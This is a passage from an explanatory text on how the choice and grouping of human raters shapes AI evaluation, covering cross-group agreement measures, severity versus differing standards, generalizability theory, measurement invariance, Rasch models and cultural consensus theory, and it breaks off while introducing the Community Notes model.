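Experts can notice faults that users can't, but they may care about different things. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024), three chatbot developers, 54 students and 32 crowd workers judged conversations with four chatbots. The developers saw much larger differences between the bots. On grammar, for example, the average gap between two bots was 1.10 standard deviations in the developers' ratings and 0.43 to 0.58 in the other groups'. Yet the developers agreed with the other groups about individual conversations at least as well as those groups agreed with one another. Perhaps the developers noticed the same flaws but marked them down more heavily.

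Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to gauge lay people's opinions of a chatbot. Their study included only three developers, all from one university project, so it can't show whether developers in general judge chatbots differently from lay people. They also found that scores on a five-point scale varied less between groups of reviewers than choices between two conversations did. An evaluator who must rely on unrepresentative reviewers may therefore do better to ask for scores.

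Doctors are a harder case because a health assistant clearly needs them as reviewers. HealthBench drew on 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That is impressive variety for one profession, but it averages only about four doctors per country. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why they disagreed. About 82 percent of the variation was specific to the case, and neither the individual doctor nor the area of medicine had a detectable effect.

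For a developer, this suggests that testing more cases will usually help more than swapping one doctor for another. But the 82 percent is whatever the other factors left unexplained, so it includes inconsistency as well as real difficulty. The analysis also compares doctors only with other doctors. If they all assume that a patient can get a blood test by Friday, their disagreements won't reveal that assumption, though a patient in a village without a laboratory would notice it.

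The influence of a profession is harder still to detect when nobody can check the verdict. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written proposals for research in their own field. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not been in the same discussion. The figures were:

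| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |

The first figure is barely above chance, and discussion alone did not improve it. The final test uses only 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement on these is 77 percent.

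Comparing each researcher with the other pair was a good choice because it means the agreement doesn't come merely from partners persuading each other. In 17 percent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, an error that discussion can fix. But 23 percent came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and another 21 percent from different views of what makes research valuable. People with the same mentors and reading may agree on such questions without being right.

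All ten researchers worked in the UK or the US and came from two organisations, a fellowship programme and a research centre. The human-written proposals that inspired the AI-written ones came from the same small field. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers' views may not represent those of others in AI safety. The 77 percent could therefore reflect good judgement, a professional culture or both. Showing the 92 comparisons to researchers from other countries and to some who doubt the field's main assumptions would help separate these explanations. If the newcomers agreed just as often, a narrow professional culture would be a less likely cause.

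Most systems need both experts and users as reviewers, and each group should be asked different questions. For medical advice, a doctor should judge whether the advice is sound, and a patient should say what they would do after reading it. If the patient's plan is dangerous, the answer has failed even if the doctor finds the advice sound.

### Letting communities write the criteria

Reviewers usually start work after someone else has decided what a good answer is. Even a well-chosen panel can then apply the wrong standard, as happened when HealthBench's criteria required a chatbot in Mumbai to mention American law. Johnson and colleagues divide measurement into defining the concept, turning the definition into an instrument such as a rubric and scoring instructions, and applying that instrument. They involved people in the first step. In hour-long online workshops, people from three communities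 explained how AI-generated images should and should not show objects that mattered to them.

Johnson and colleagues deliberately chose small communities. Participants from Kerala discussed a white and gold sari and a long racing boat, while those from neighbouring Tamil Nadu discussed a board game and a drum. An international company would probably count both groups as "Indian", but the researchers separated them because someone from Tamil Nadu might not know the boat well. They limited the third group, blind and low-vision people, to the UK because local conditions, such as public funding for equipment in schools, affect which devices people use and know.

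The method has risks. The researchers chose the objects, with guidance from team members from each community, so the participants did not decide what was worth measuring. A rubric also records the opinions of whoever attended the workshops, and later users may mistake them for the opinion of everyone in Kerala. A good safeguard would be to have a second group from the same community apply the rubric and report where it seems wrong.

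Johnson and colleagues treated participants as experts on their own experience rather than as representatives of a whole population. This is also a good defence against tokenism, or including someone for the sake of appearances. A panel that expects its one blind member to speak for all blind people gets one person's opinion and undeserved credit for inclusion. Recruiting several blind members helps because they can disagree with one another. Reviewers' objections also need to be able to change the product. A company wastes patients' effort if it invites their comments a week before launch, when it has no time left to alter the assistant.

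A community given real influence will sometimes disagree with experts. People with diabetes who intend to fast for Ramadan may want a criterion that rewards practical help with fasting, while some doctors would prefer the assistant to discourage it. Neither group should simply outvote the other, because the doctors know how likely fasting is to cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the patients know that many people will fast whatever the assistant tells them. A rubric could require the answer to state the danger plainly, urge the user to agree a plan with their doctor beforehand, and explain which symptoms mean they must break the fast.

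## Comparing agreement within and between groups

Suppose Kenyan and British raters judged the same health answers. A simple way to see whether the two groups apply the same standard is to compare how well Kenyans agree with one another and with Britons. If a Kenyan and a Briton agree as well as two Kenyans do, a rater's country makes little difference to these judgements.

### Agreement between raters from different groups

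Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo introduced a measure for this purpose, called *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021). The formula has the same form as alpha:

κₓ = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Each pair of raters now consists of one person from each group. Dₒ is their average disagreement about the same item, and Dₑ is their average disagreement when one person's rating of an item is compared with the other's rating of a randomly chosen item. If Kenyan–British pairs disagree on 20 percent of answers, and would disagree on 50 percent if items were matched at random, their cross-group agreement is 1 − 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.60. Wong and colleagues built the measure on Cohen's kappa because alpha assumes that everyone uses any given label equally often, and two groups may not. Computing alpha on cross-group pairs gives nearly the same number unless one group uses some label much more often than the other.

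They tried the measure on about four million judgements of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The videos, platform and rating form were the same in each city. Three of the results look like this:

| Emotion | Cities compared | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 |
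| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest recognised sadness in much the same faces. For contentment, a researcher who used only the Kuala Lumpur panel would have reported good agreement, and one who used only the Mexico City panel might have too, but the two panels agreed with each other no better than chance. The panels may have read the faces differently or understood the word "contentment" differently, and we can't tell which from the agreement figures.

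### The group association index

Prabhakaran and colleagues combine the two kinds of agreement in their GRASP framework, whose name is short for Group Associations in Perspectives. Their group association index is

index = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement

where cross-group agreement compares the group's members with everyone else on the panel. Consider three hypothetical groups:

| In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index |
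|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

If agreement is 0.60 within a group and 0.58 with outsiders, members agree fairly well with one another and almost as well with outsiders, so their verdicts would probably hold for the other groups on the panel. If it is 0.60 within the group and 0.30 with outsiders, members share a standard that outsiders only partly accept. An evaluator who used this group alone would see respectable agreement and no sign that others judge differently. If both figures are 0.20, group membership makes no difference, but raters agree so little that there is hardly any common verdict to apply to other groups.

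Indices of 1.03 and 1.0 look similar, even when one describes a broadly shared judgement and the other something close to noise. An index of 2.0 could come from in-group and cross-group agreement of 0.60 and 0.30, or of 0.04 and 0.02. The ratio also becomes meaningless when cross-group agreement is near zero. For contentment, Mexico City's index against Kuala Lumpur would be about −13. Its index against Budapest would be about 1.5 for awe and 1.1 for sadness, although the gap between in-group and cross-group agreement is 0.04 for both emotions. Reports should therefore always give the index with the two agreement figures used to calculate it.

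Wong and colleagues offer an alternative that uses the in-group agreement of both groups:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(in-group agreement of X × in-group agreement of Y)

This ratio approximates the correlation between the two groups' average ratings if each group were large enough for individual noise to cancel out. It is 0.91 for sadness and 0.69 for awe. Large panels in Mexico City and Budapest would therefore probably rank faces by awe in a fairly similar order, even though any two individuals agree very little. The ratio should also be reported with the agreement figures used to calculate it, because dividing by very low agreement magnifies any error in the estimate.

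### Testing whether a group difference is due to chance

Any random handful of raters will agree with one another slightly more or less than with the rest of a panel. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether a demographic group differs more than a random handful would:

1. Calculate the group's in-group agreement, cross-group agreement and index.
2. Leave every rating with the person who gave it, but shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, as if people at a party had swapped name tags.
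3. Calculate the same figures for the people who now carry the group's tags.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 1,000.
5. Count how often a shuffled figure is more extreme than the real one. That share is the p-value.

Many standard tests treat each rating as independent, although a harsh rater may give hundreds of harsh ratings. Shuffling raters between groups, while keeping each rater's ratings together, avoids this mistake. But the published formula counts only the shuffled figures on the same side of the median as the real one, so with a cut-off of 0.05, chance alone would make about 10 percent of groups look unusual, rather than 5 percent. Prabhakaran and colleagues also tested dozens of groups, so they mark which results survive a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms, and those results deserve the most trust.

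They applied GRASP to the 350 DICES conversations and to D3, the 21-country collection of comments rated for offensiveness:

| Data set and group | In-group | Cross-group | Index | Index survives correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES: White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes |
| DICES: Latino women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | No |
| DICES: Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | No |
| D3: Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | Yes |
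| D3: North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | Yes |
| D3: Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 | Yes |
| D3: region including China | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 | No |
| D3: over-50s in that region | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 | Yes |

In DICES, neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but combinations of ethnicity and gender did. White men were unusually cohesive because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". White women had an index of only 0.75, so the index for all White raters was below 1. An index below 1 suggests that a label groups people who judge differently. A broad label can also hide a cohesive subgroup. In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues found an index of 1.03 for the youngest raters but 1.38 for the youngest Black raters. The DICES results rest on few people, since the panel had only nine White men and nine Asian women.

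D3 has far more raters, and most of its regions had an index significantly above 1, but in-group agreement was no higher than 0.143 in any region. Raters from Sub-Saharan Africa agreed with each other somewhat more than with outsiders, but still very little. Older people in the region including China had no strong common standard either, even though their index of 2.23 is similar to that of the hypothetical group with 0.60 and 0.30.

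D3 also has an index of 2.17 for people who gave their gender as "other". Only 41 of the 4,309 raters did so, and each rated about 35 comments, so probably only a few pairs of them rated the same comments.

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using the highest index within each demographic characteristic to decide which kinds of diversity to recruit for. This favours characteristics that divide the panel into many small groups, because the highest of many noisy values is likely to be high by chance. It is safer to recruit more people from a group with a high index and check whether the index stays high.

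### Severity and different standards

The index has a deeper problem. It can rise because one group is harsher about everything or because it objects to different things. To separate these, an evaluator can split each rating into parts. For item *i*, judged by rater *r* from group *g*:

y_igr = μ + item_i + group_g + rater_r + (item × group)_ig + residual_igr

Here μ is the overall average rating. The item term is how far above or below that average raters as a whole place the item. The group and rater terms measure severity, which is how harshly or mildly a group, or an individual within it, generally rates. The item-by-group interaction is how much more or less a group likes the item than the other terms predict, and the residual is whatever remains, including carelessness.

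Suppose two groups rate four answers from 1 to 5, and each group's average rating is as follows:

| Groups differ only in severity | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

| Groups rank the answers differently | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
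| Group 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The interaction for a cell is its rating, minus the item's average, minus the group's average, plus the overall average. When the groups differ only in severity, every interaction is zero. For Group 1 and answer A, it is 5 − 4.5 − 3.5 + 3 = 0. Both groups rank the answers in the same order, and subtracting a point from Group 1's ratings makes the two sets identical. When the groups rank the answers differently, the interaction for the same cell is 5 − 4 − 3.5 + 3.5 = 1, and no adjustment to a group's average will make the ratings match. Only this second pattern shows that the groups apply different standards. Comparing the groups' averages would miss it, because the averages are equal here but differ by a full point in the first case.

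The group association index is misleading here too. If members of each group agreed perfectly with each other, and disagreement were measured by squared differences, the groups that differ only in severity would have a cross-group agreement of 0.71 and an index of 1.4, which is higher than the index for any whole region in D3.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed the DICES conversations, including one in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Ethnicity had no clear effect across the whole data set, so this gap looks like an interaction between ethnicity and the content of the conversation. But among 350 conversations, a few gaps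 this large would appear by chance.

A multilevel model handles this better because it estimates how much such gaps vary across all the items and gives less weight to an isolated large gap. Homan and colleagues describe a term that gives ethnicity a separate effect in each conversation, which is the item-by-group interaction. Their main models use a coarser version, in which the effect of ethnicity depends on how harmful experts considered the conversation. Models with this coarser interaction predicted the ratings only slightly better than models without it.

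Saakyan and colleagues prefer multilevel models to agreement indices because the models work with unbalanced panels and can separate the effect of culture from those of age and gender. That is a good reason, but a multilevel model can detect different standards between groups only if it includes the interaction between group and item, and theirs does not. Estimating that interaction requires at least two raters from each group on many of the same items, because with only one, the group's standard can't be distinguished from that rater's own preference.

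### How many groups, and how many raters in each

Generalizability theory, which educational testers developed for problems such as grading essays, uses this split to plan a panel. An evaluator estimates the size of each part from a pilot study, then calculates how reliable other designs would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that two human raters marking two writing tasks per student would give a reliability coefficient of 0.81, where 1 means no error.

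Kishore (2026) sets out the method in a tutorial called *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, with prompts and AI models as the sources of error. The same formulas work for groups and raters. With *G* groups and *n* raters in each, the error that affects how items are ranked is

σ²_error = σ²_(item × group) / G + σ²_residual / (G · n)

and the generalizability coefficient is

σ²_item / (σ²_item + σ²_error)

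If actual score levels matter, as when an answer must average at least 4, the error also includes severity: σ²_group / G + σ²_rater / (G · n). Suppose a pilot study gives variances of 1.0 for items, 0.3 for the interaction, 1.2 for the residual, 0.1 for group severity and 0.4 for individual severity. The options are then:

| Panel | Ratings per item | Coefficient for ranking items | Coefficient for score levels |
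|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 12 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 1 group of 48 | 48 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 2 groups of 6 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 groups of 3 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 4 groups of 12 | 48 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Splitting the same 12 ratings among four groups helps much more than collecting four times as many from one group. A single group's coefficient for ranking can't exceed 1 / 1.3, or 0.77, because adding members doesn't reduce the interaction. If the interaction were close to zero, all the panels with 12 raters would rank items equally reliably, and the evaluator could recruit whoever was easiest to find.

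These coefficients are averages over all groups, so one can be high even when an answer fails one of the groups. The evaluator also has to decide whether the groups are a sample from many possible ones, which Kishore calls random, or the only ones that matter, which Kishore calls fixed. If a service has exactly four groups of users, the differences between them no longer count as error, and the coefficient for four groups of three rises from 0.85 to 0.91. The higher figure applies only to those four groups, so using it to support a launch in a fifth country would be a mistake.

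A pilot study with few groups also gives a poor estimate of how much groups differ. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance in severity among three AI models was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.1. An evaluator who sampled only three countries would get an equally imprecise estimate of how much countries in general differ in severity.

### Does "helpful" mean the same to each group?

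All these calculations assume that everyone understood the question and used the scale in the same way, a condition survey researchers call measurement invariance. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) explains that this condition makes scores comparable but not necessarily equal. Two groups can have very different averages on a scale that works well for both.

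The usual test needs several questions about the same thing. Suppose raters score whether an answer was useful, clear and worth recommending. For each question, a person's response *y* depends on how helpful they really found the answer, η:

y = ν_g + λ_g · η + ε

The loading λ_g is how strongly the response rises with helpfulness in group *g*, the intercept ν_g is the level it starts from, and ε is error. Suppose two groups both have a loading of 0.7, but one has an intercept of 1.0 and the other 0.5. People who find an answer equally helpful (η = 4) will rate it 3.8 in the first group and 3.3 in the second because the groups use the scale differently.

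Leitgöb and colleagues describe three levels of invariance, each of which permits more than the one before:

| Level | What must hold in every group | What an evaluator may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the same underlying quality | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Loadings are also equal | How helpfulness relates to something else, such as length |
| Scalar | Intercepts are also equal | Average helpfulness |

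In many AI evaluations, raters answer only one question, such as "How helpful was this answer?", so researchers can't run this test. Adding two or three related questions would make it possible.

A closely related check, differential item functioning, looks for individual questions that work differently across groups. An "item" here is a question in a test or questionnaire, not an answer that raters judge. The evaluator checks whether people from two groups who gave similar responses overall still differ on one question. Suppose a questionnaire asks separately whether an answer was accurate, clear and direct, but the translation of "direct" suggests rudeness. People who read the translation will give lower scores on the question about directness than equally satisfied people who read the original.

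*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) found such a problem in a two-language questionnaire about AI agents for online dating. The questions about sending one's own agent worked equivalently in both languages, but on two questions about being contacted by somebody else's agent, people who answered in English needed a more favourable attitude before they chose anything above the lowest response. One explanation in the paper is that sending an agent is a private matter of saving time, while accepting contact from one depends on norms about politeness and authenticity. If so, questions about whether an answer saved time may translate better than questions about whether it was appropriate. But two questions are little evidence, and a clumsy translation could have had the same effect.

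The statistics can show that a question is faulty, but rarely why. Leitgöb and colleagues therefore also discuss ways to prevent the problem, including careful translation and interviews in which people explain how they understood a question. For a panel in three languages, asking ten speakers of each what a 4 means to them would take little effort and could avoid much statistical correction later.

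### The Rasch equation and the meaning of a 4

The many-facet Rasch model puts items, questions and raters on a common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives score *k* rather than the score below it. For helpfulness ratings, θ is how helpful the answer is, δ is how hard it is to score well on this question, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to score *k*. If an answer has θ = 2, the question has δ = 0.5 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, a rater with zero severity has log-odds of 1, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0 and the two scores are equally likely. A 4 from the harsher rater is therefore stronger evidence that the answer is good, and the estimate of θ accounts for this.

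*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) uses this model to combine people's responses to ten questions about social media comments, and interprets α as the rater's perspective. The data set now has ratings of 50,070 comments by 11,143 people. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that the question about genocide originally had five possible responses, but the researchers who built the data set reduced these to two because the thresholds didn't work properly for human raters. On a working scale, each higher score should need a more extreme comment. If the threshold for a 4 is lower than the threshold for a 3, the scores don't mean what they appear to mean, even if raters agree. Among AI raters, Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds on a question about violence despite an alpha of 0.758.

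An evaluator can check whether a 4 means the same to each group by estimating each group's thresholds separately and comparing them. *VetScore* (2026), a study of how harmful people found claims in AI answers about veterinary medicine, estimates a separate set of thresholds for each rater. This is more realistic, since one person may avoid the top score while another gives it often, but it needs many ratings from each person.

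The basic Rasch model gives each rater a single level of severity, so it can correct for harshness but can't represent different standards. A group that ranks answers in its own order will fit the model poorly. Rasch analysts hold that data should fit the model, not that the model should be changed to fit the data, and the hate speech project used fit statistics to help remove poor raters. Since a minority standard can look like carelessness, an evaluator should check whether one group is overrepresented among the badly fitting raters before removing anyone.

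Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) avoid assuming a common scale in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. They take all the items to which a group gave a particular harm score and calculate the share that reference raters called unsafe. This share should rise with each score. If it were 10 percent for a group's 0s, 40 percent for both its 1s and its 2s, and 90 percent for its 3s, the group's 1s and 2s would mean the same thing. Adding a constant to the group's scores could not fix that. The method's weakness is that the reference raters are either a panel trained in a company's safety policy or the rest of the crowd, so a group that uses the scale carefully but objects to different things would also score badly.

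### How strict must invariance be?

Exact invariance is rare when researchers compare many countries, and in large samples the traditional test rejects invariance even when the differences are trivial. Researchers disagree about what to do when invariance fails. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) call non-invariance "an overstated problem". They argue that it doesn't prove that cultures understand the questions differently, and that it has little effect on how a measure relates to other variables. Welzel has a stake in this because he co-created the Inglehart-Welzel map, which compares countries by their answers to such questions.

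*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2022) replies that these arguments contain conceptual and statistical errors. Part of the dispute is whether survey answers reflect one underlying value, as the standard test assumes, or are components that together make it up. Ratings of accuracy, clarity and tone could likewise reflect helpfulness or be separate components of it. If they are separate components, we have no reason to expect them to rise and fall together, and we may learn little from a failed test about whether groups understood the questions.

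In *The mismeasure of culture* (2025), Kusano, Napier and Jost argue that invariance standards, which grew out of concerns about fairness when tests decide individuals' futures, seldom suit comparisons of whole societies. They would instead check whether country scores relate to other facts in the way theory predicts. Sterner and Goretzko simulated that check in *The mismeasure of comparability* (2026). They found that differences in how countries used the scale could weaken a real correlation, but could also inflate it if they ran in the same direction as the real differences, so a measure could pass the check partly because of its bias.

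In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed a survey of how much 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions trusted scientists. Scalar invariance failed, but in this survey the choice of questions affected the rankings more than that failure did. The statistical correction worked for only two of the four qualities in the survey, so Yang and Ma dropped the other two. Together, the correction and the dropped qualities changed the rank of 62 of the 68 places, typically by three positions and at most by 15, although the old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.97. Dropping the two qualities without any correction also changed the rank of 62 places, again typically by three positions. Applying the correction then moved 36 of the 68 places, typically by one position.

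How much invariance an AI evaluation needs depends on the decision it informs. A company that wants to know whether Brazilians are more satisfied than Germans needs something close to scalar invariance, because it is comparing averages between groups. The same goes for a company that launches its assistant only where the average rating is at least 4. But a company that wants to know which of two assistants Germans prefer can compare German ratings of the two, because the raters' severity affects both equally. An evaluator who can't establish invariance should therefore compare systems within each group and avoid comparing scores between groups.

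### When every sampled group shares a wider culture

None of these methods can detect a standard that every group on the panel shares. If all the groups overrate long answers, the calculation counts the extra points as part of the answers' quality. Kishore simulated this flaw with AI raters that rewarded length more than the simulated human raters did, and the AI raters' generalizability coefficient was still 0.93. Only a comparison with the human ratings revealed the bias, which was 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of length. If the human raters had shared the bias, that comparison would have missed it too.

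The hypothetical group's scores of 0.60 and 0.58 therefore have two possible explanations. The answers may be good or bad for everyone, or the groups may belong to one wider culture. If the raters all come from a single crowd-work platform, that culture could be the platform's own. Measurement invariance wouldn't distinguish these explanations either, because people with a common background may well understand "helpful" in the same way.

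Saakyan and colleagues plotted the raters from eight safety data sets on the Inglehart-Welzel map and found two quadrants underrepresented: places that combine traditional with self-expression values, and places that combine secular with survival values. Adding users from those places, or people who have never done online rating work, can help reveal whether the original raters agreed because they shared a standard that others don't. If agreement between groups falls when the newcomers join, the earlier agreement was at least partly local. If it holds, a culture confined to the original groups becomes a less likely explanation, but agreement would also stay high if the newcomers made the same mistake as the original raters.

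## Testing for one shared standard or several

The agreement measures described so far compare groups that the evaluator named in advance, such as Kenyans and Britons. But raters may split into groups that nobody thought to record. Other methods start from the ratings and look for signs that raters followed one standard or several.

### Inferring an answer key from agreement

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they question people about an unfamiliar culture, because they don't know the right answers and so can't mark anyone's. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate, from agreement alone, the group's answer key (the answers it treats as correct) and each person's competence (the share of those answers that the person knows). Their method, cultural consensus theory, assumes that everyone draws on the same key, that people answer independently,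 and that each person's competence is the same for every question.

On a true-or-false question, person *i* knows the answer with probability D_i and otherwise guesses, choosing either answer with equal probability. Two people both know the answer with probability D_i · D_j, and then they always match. In all other cases at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time. The share of questions on which they match is therefore

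M_ij = D_i · D_j + (1 − D_i · D_j) / 2

which rearranges to

2 · M_ij − 1 = D_i · D_j

The left side is the corrected match. If two people match on 82 percent of questions, their corrected match is 0.64. If they are equally competent, each has a competence of 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

But two people with competences of 1.0 and 0.64 would match just as often. A third person resolves the ambiguity. Suppose the corrected matches are 0.72 between Ann and Ben, 0.45 between Ann and Cat, and 0.40 between Ben and Cat. Then Ann's competence is

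√(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = 0.9

and the same calculation gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Cat. In larger groups there are more equations than unknowns, so the researcher looks for the competences that fit all the pairs best.

The researcher then infers the answer key by a weighted vote, giving a person with competence D a weight of ln[(1 + D) / (1 − D)]. The weight is 2.20 for a competence of 0.8 and 0.41 for a competence of 0.2, so one person at 0.8 outvotes five at 0.2.

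Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who judged 40 general-knowledge statements. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence estimated from the students' actual scores, and the inferred answer key was right about 39 of the 40 statements. Even with only four students, two of them weak, it was right about 37. The full group's key was wrong only about the statement that an actor named Burton played Spartacus. Kirk Douglas played him, but most of the students believed the statement, so the key listed it as true.

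### Is there only one key?

If everyone uses the same key, the corrected match for each pair is the product of their two competences. A single factor, with one number per person, then accounts for the whole table of matches apart from chance variation. Factor analysis extracts factors in order of how much they explain, as measured by their eigenvalues. Researchers usually accept that there is one key if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second and nobody has a negative score on the first factor. For the 41 students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of just over 5.

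Romney and colleagues also applied the test to interviews about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor accounted for 69 percent of the variation and the second for 8 percent. When they said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores. Many writers had assumed that Latin Americans shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies. Romney and colleagues then analysed the 12 people with positive scores separately, in case there were two rival answer keys, but those 12 didn't share a key either. A group can therefore fail the test because it has several standards or because it has none.

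Passing is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a panel consists of two equally large groups of equally competent raters, whose keys agree on a share *a* of the questions. Ignoring chance variation, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is

a / (1 − a)

If the keys differ on a quarter of the questions, the ratio is exactly 3. If they differ on a tenth, the ratio is 9 and the panel passes easily, even though that tenth could include every question on which a wrong answer is dangerous.

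Small groups are even easier to miss. If a tenth of the raters used a key unrelated to the majority's, the eigenvalue ratio would also be 9, and the estimated competence of those raters would be about zero. Raters with a different standard would look as if they knew nothing, which is also a risk for badly fitting raters in the Rasch model. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative to the eigenvalue ratio for judging how well a single key fits.

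### A shared key can be wrong

Even when a group clearly shares a single answer key, that key may be false or harmful. Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues studied beliefs about bleeding after childbirth, a leading cause of maternal death, in *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* (2009). They asked 135 lay women and traditional birth attendants 234 yes-or-no questions. The first eigenvalue was 5.5 times the second and everyone's score was positive, which indicates a single key.

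The shared key included the belief that evil spirits cause life-threatening bleeding. Eighty-two percent endorsed this belief, and 89 percent said the family should go to a traditional healer if spirits were the cause. None of the 14 doctors, nurses and other trained attendants in the study blamed spirits for such bleeding, and 93 percent of them said that a retained placenta can cause forceful bleeding, compared with about a third of the other participants.

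The trained attendants agreed with one another more than the other participants did, but their key is better because medical evidence about what stops bleeding supports it, not because they agreed. The local consensus wasn't entirely harmful, since almost everyone thought excessive bleeding needed an urgent response and 95 percent considered medicine a treatment for it.

A company offering a health assistant in this district could learn a lot from the local key. For instance, people recognised dangerous bleeding by its flow rather than its colour or quantity, so a warning about "continuous, forceful bleeding" would probably be clearer than one that gave a volume. But if the company used the key to grade answers, it would reward an assistant for sending a bleeding woman to a healer. A good fit is evidence that people share a standard, but not that the standard is true or beneficial. The word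 "competence" is misleading for the same reason. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to ten AI models in *Carefully Considering Culture*, and they point out that a high score means a model's answers are close to the majority's rather than better informed.

### Models with several keys

Later models allow for more than one key. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, assign each person to one of several keys and also estimate personal habits, such as avoiding the ends of the scale. In their model, the correlation between two people's ratings is a product of three correlations:

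r(*i*, *j*) = r(*i*, *i*'s key) × r(*j*, *j*'s key) × r(*i*'s key, *j*'s key)

If two raters' scores each correlate at 0.8 with the same answer key, they correlate at 0.64 with each other. If the raters follow different keys, and those keys correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the raters falls to 0.32. The number of large eigenvalues in the raters' correlation matrix suggests how many keys there are. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) applies the same approach to ordered categories, such as a five-point scale.

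Anders and colleagues contrast their model, which estimates the consensus within each culture, with forecasting models, which pool everyone's answers to find one truth. Their approach is better suited to evaluating condolence messages, where standards may differ between cultures, than crisis-line numbers, which are either correct or incorrect.

Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, estimated the number of answer keys from the data. They analysed 2,105 American adults' answers to 62 questions about the risks, benefits and regulation of AI, and found four keys, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 followers. An evaluator who recorded only nationality would have missed all these differences. But one group was consistently more positive than the others and another consistently more negative, so some of the difference may reflect how harshly people rate rather than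 distinct ideas.

These models also need many answers from each person. To reduce this burden, Gürkan and Suchow used neural network representations to predict how each group would judge an item that nobody had rated (*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, 2023). An evaluator could use such predictions to decide which items to send to which raters, but they are a poor reason to skip the raters altogether.

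Assigning each person to a single answer key is a simplification, since people can switch between standards. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues discuss the Bangladeshi case and treat membership as a matter of how much each person draws on each set of beliefs.

### Bridging and Community Notes

Consensus models describe the standards that raters hold, while bridging methods select items that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example of bridging is Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, in which users on the social network X write short corrections, called notes, to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. An early version recommended a note when at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough faction could get its preferred notes recommended.

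Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced this rule. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

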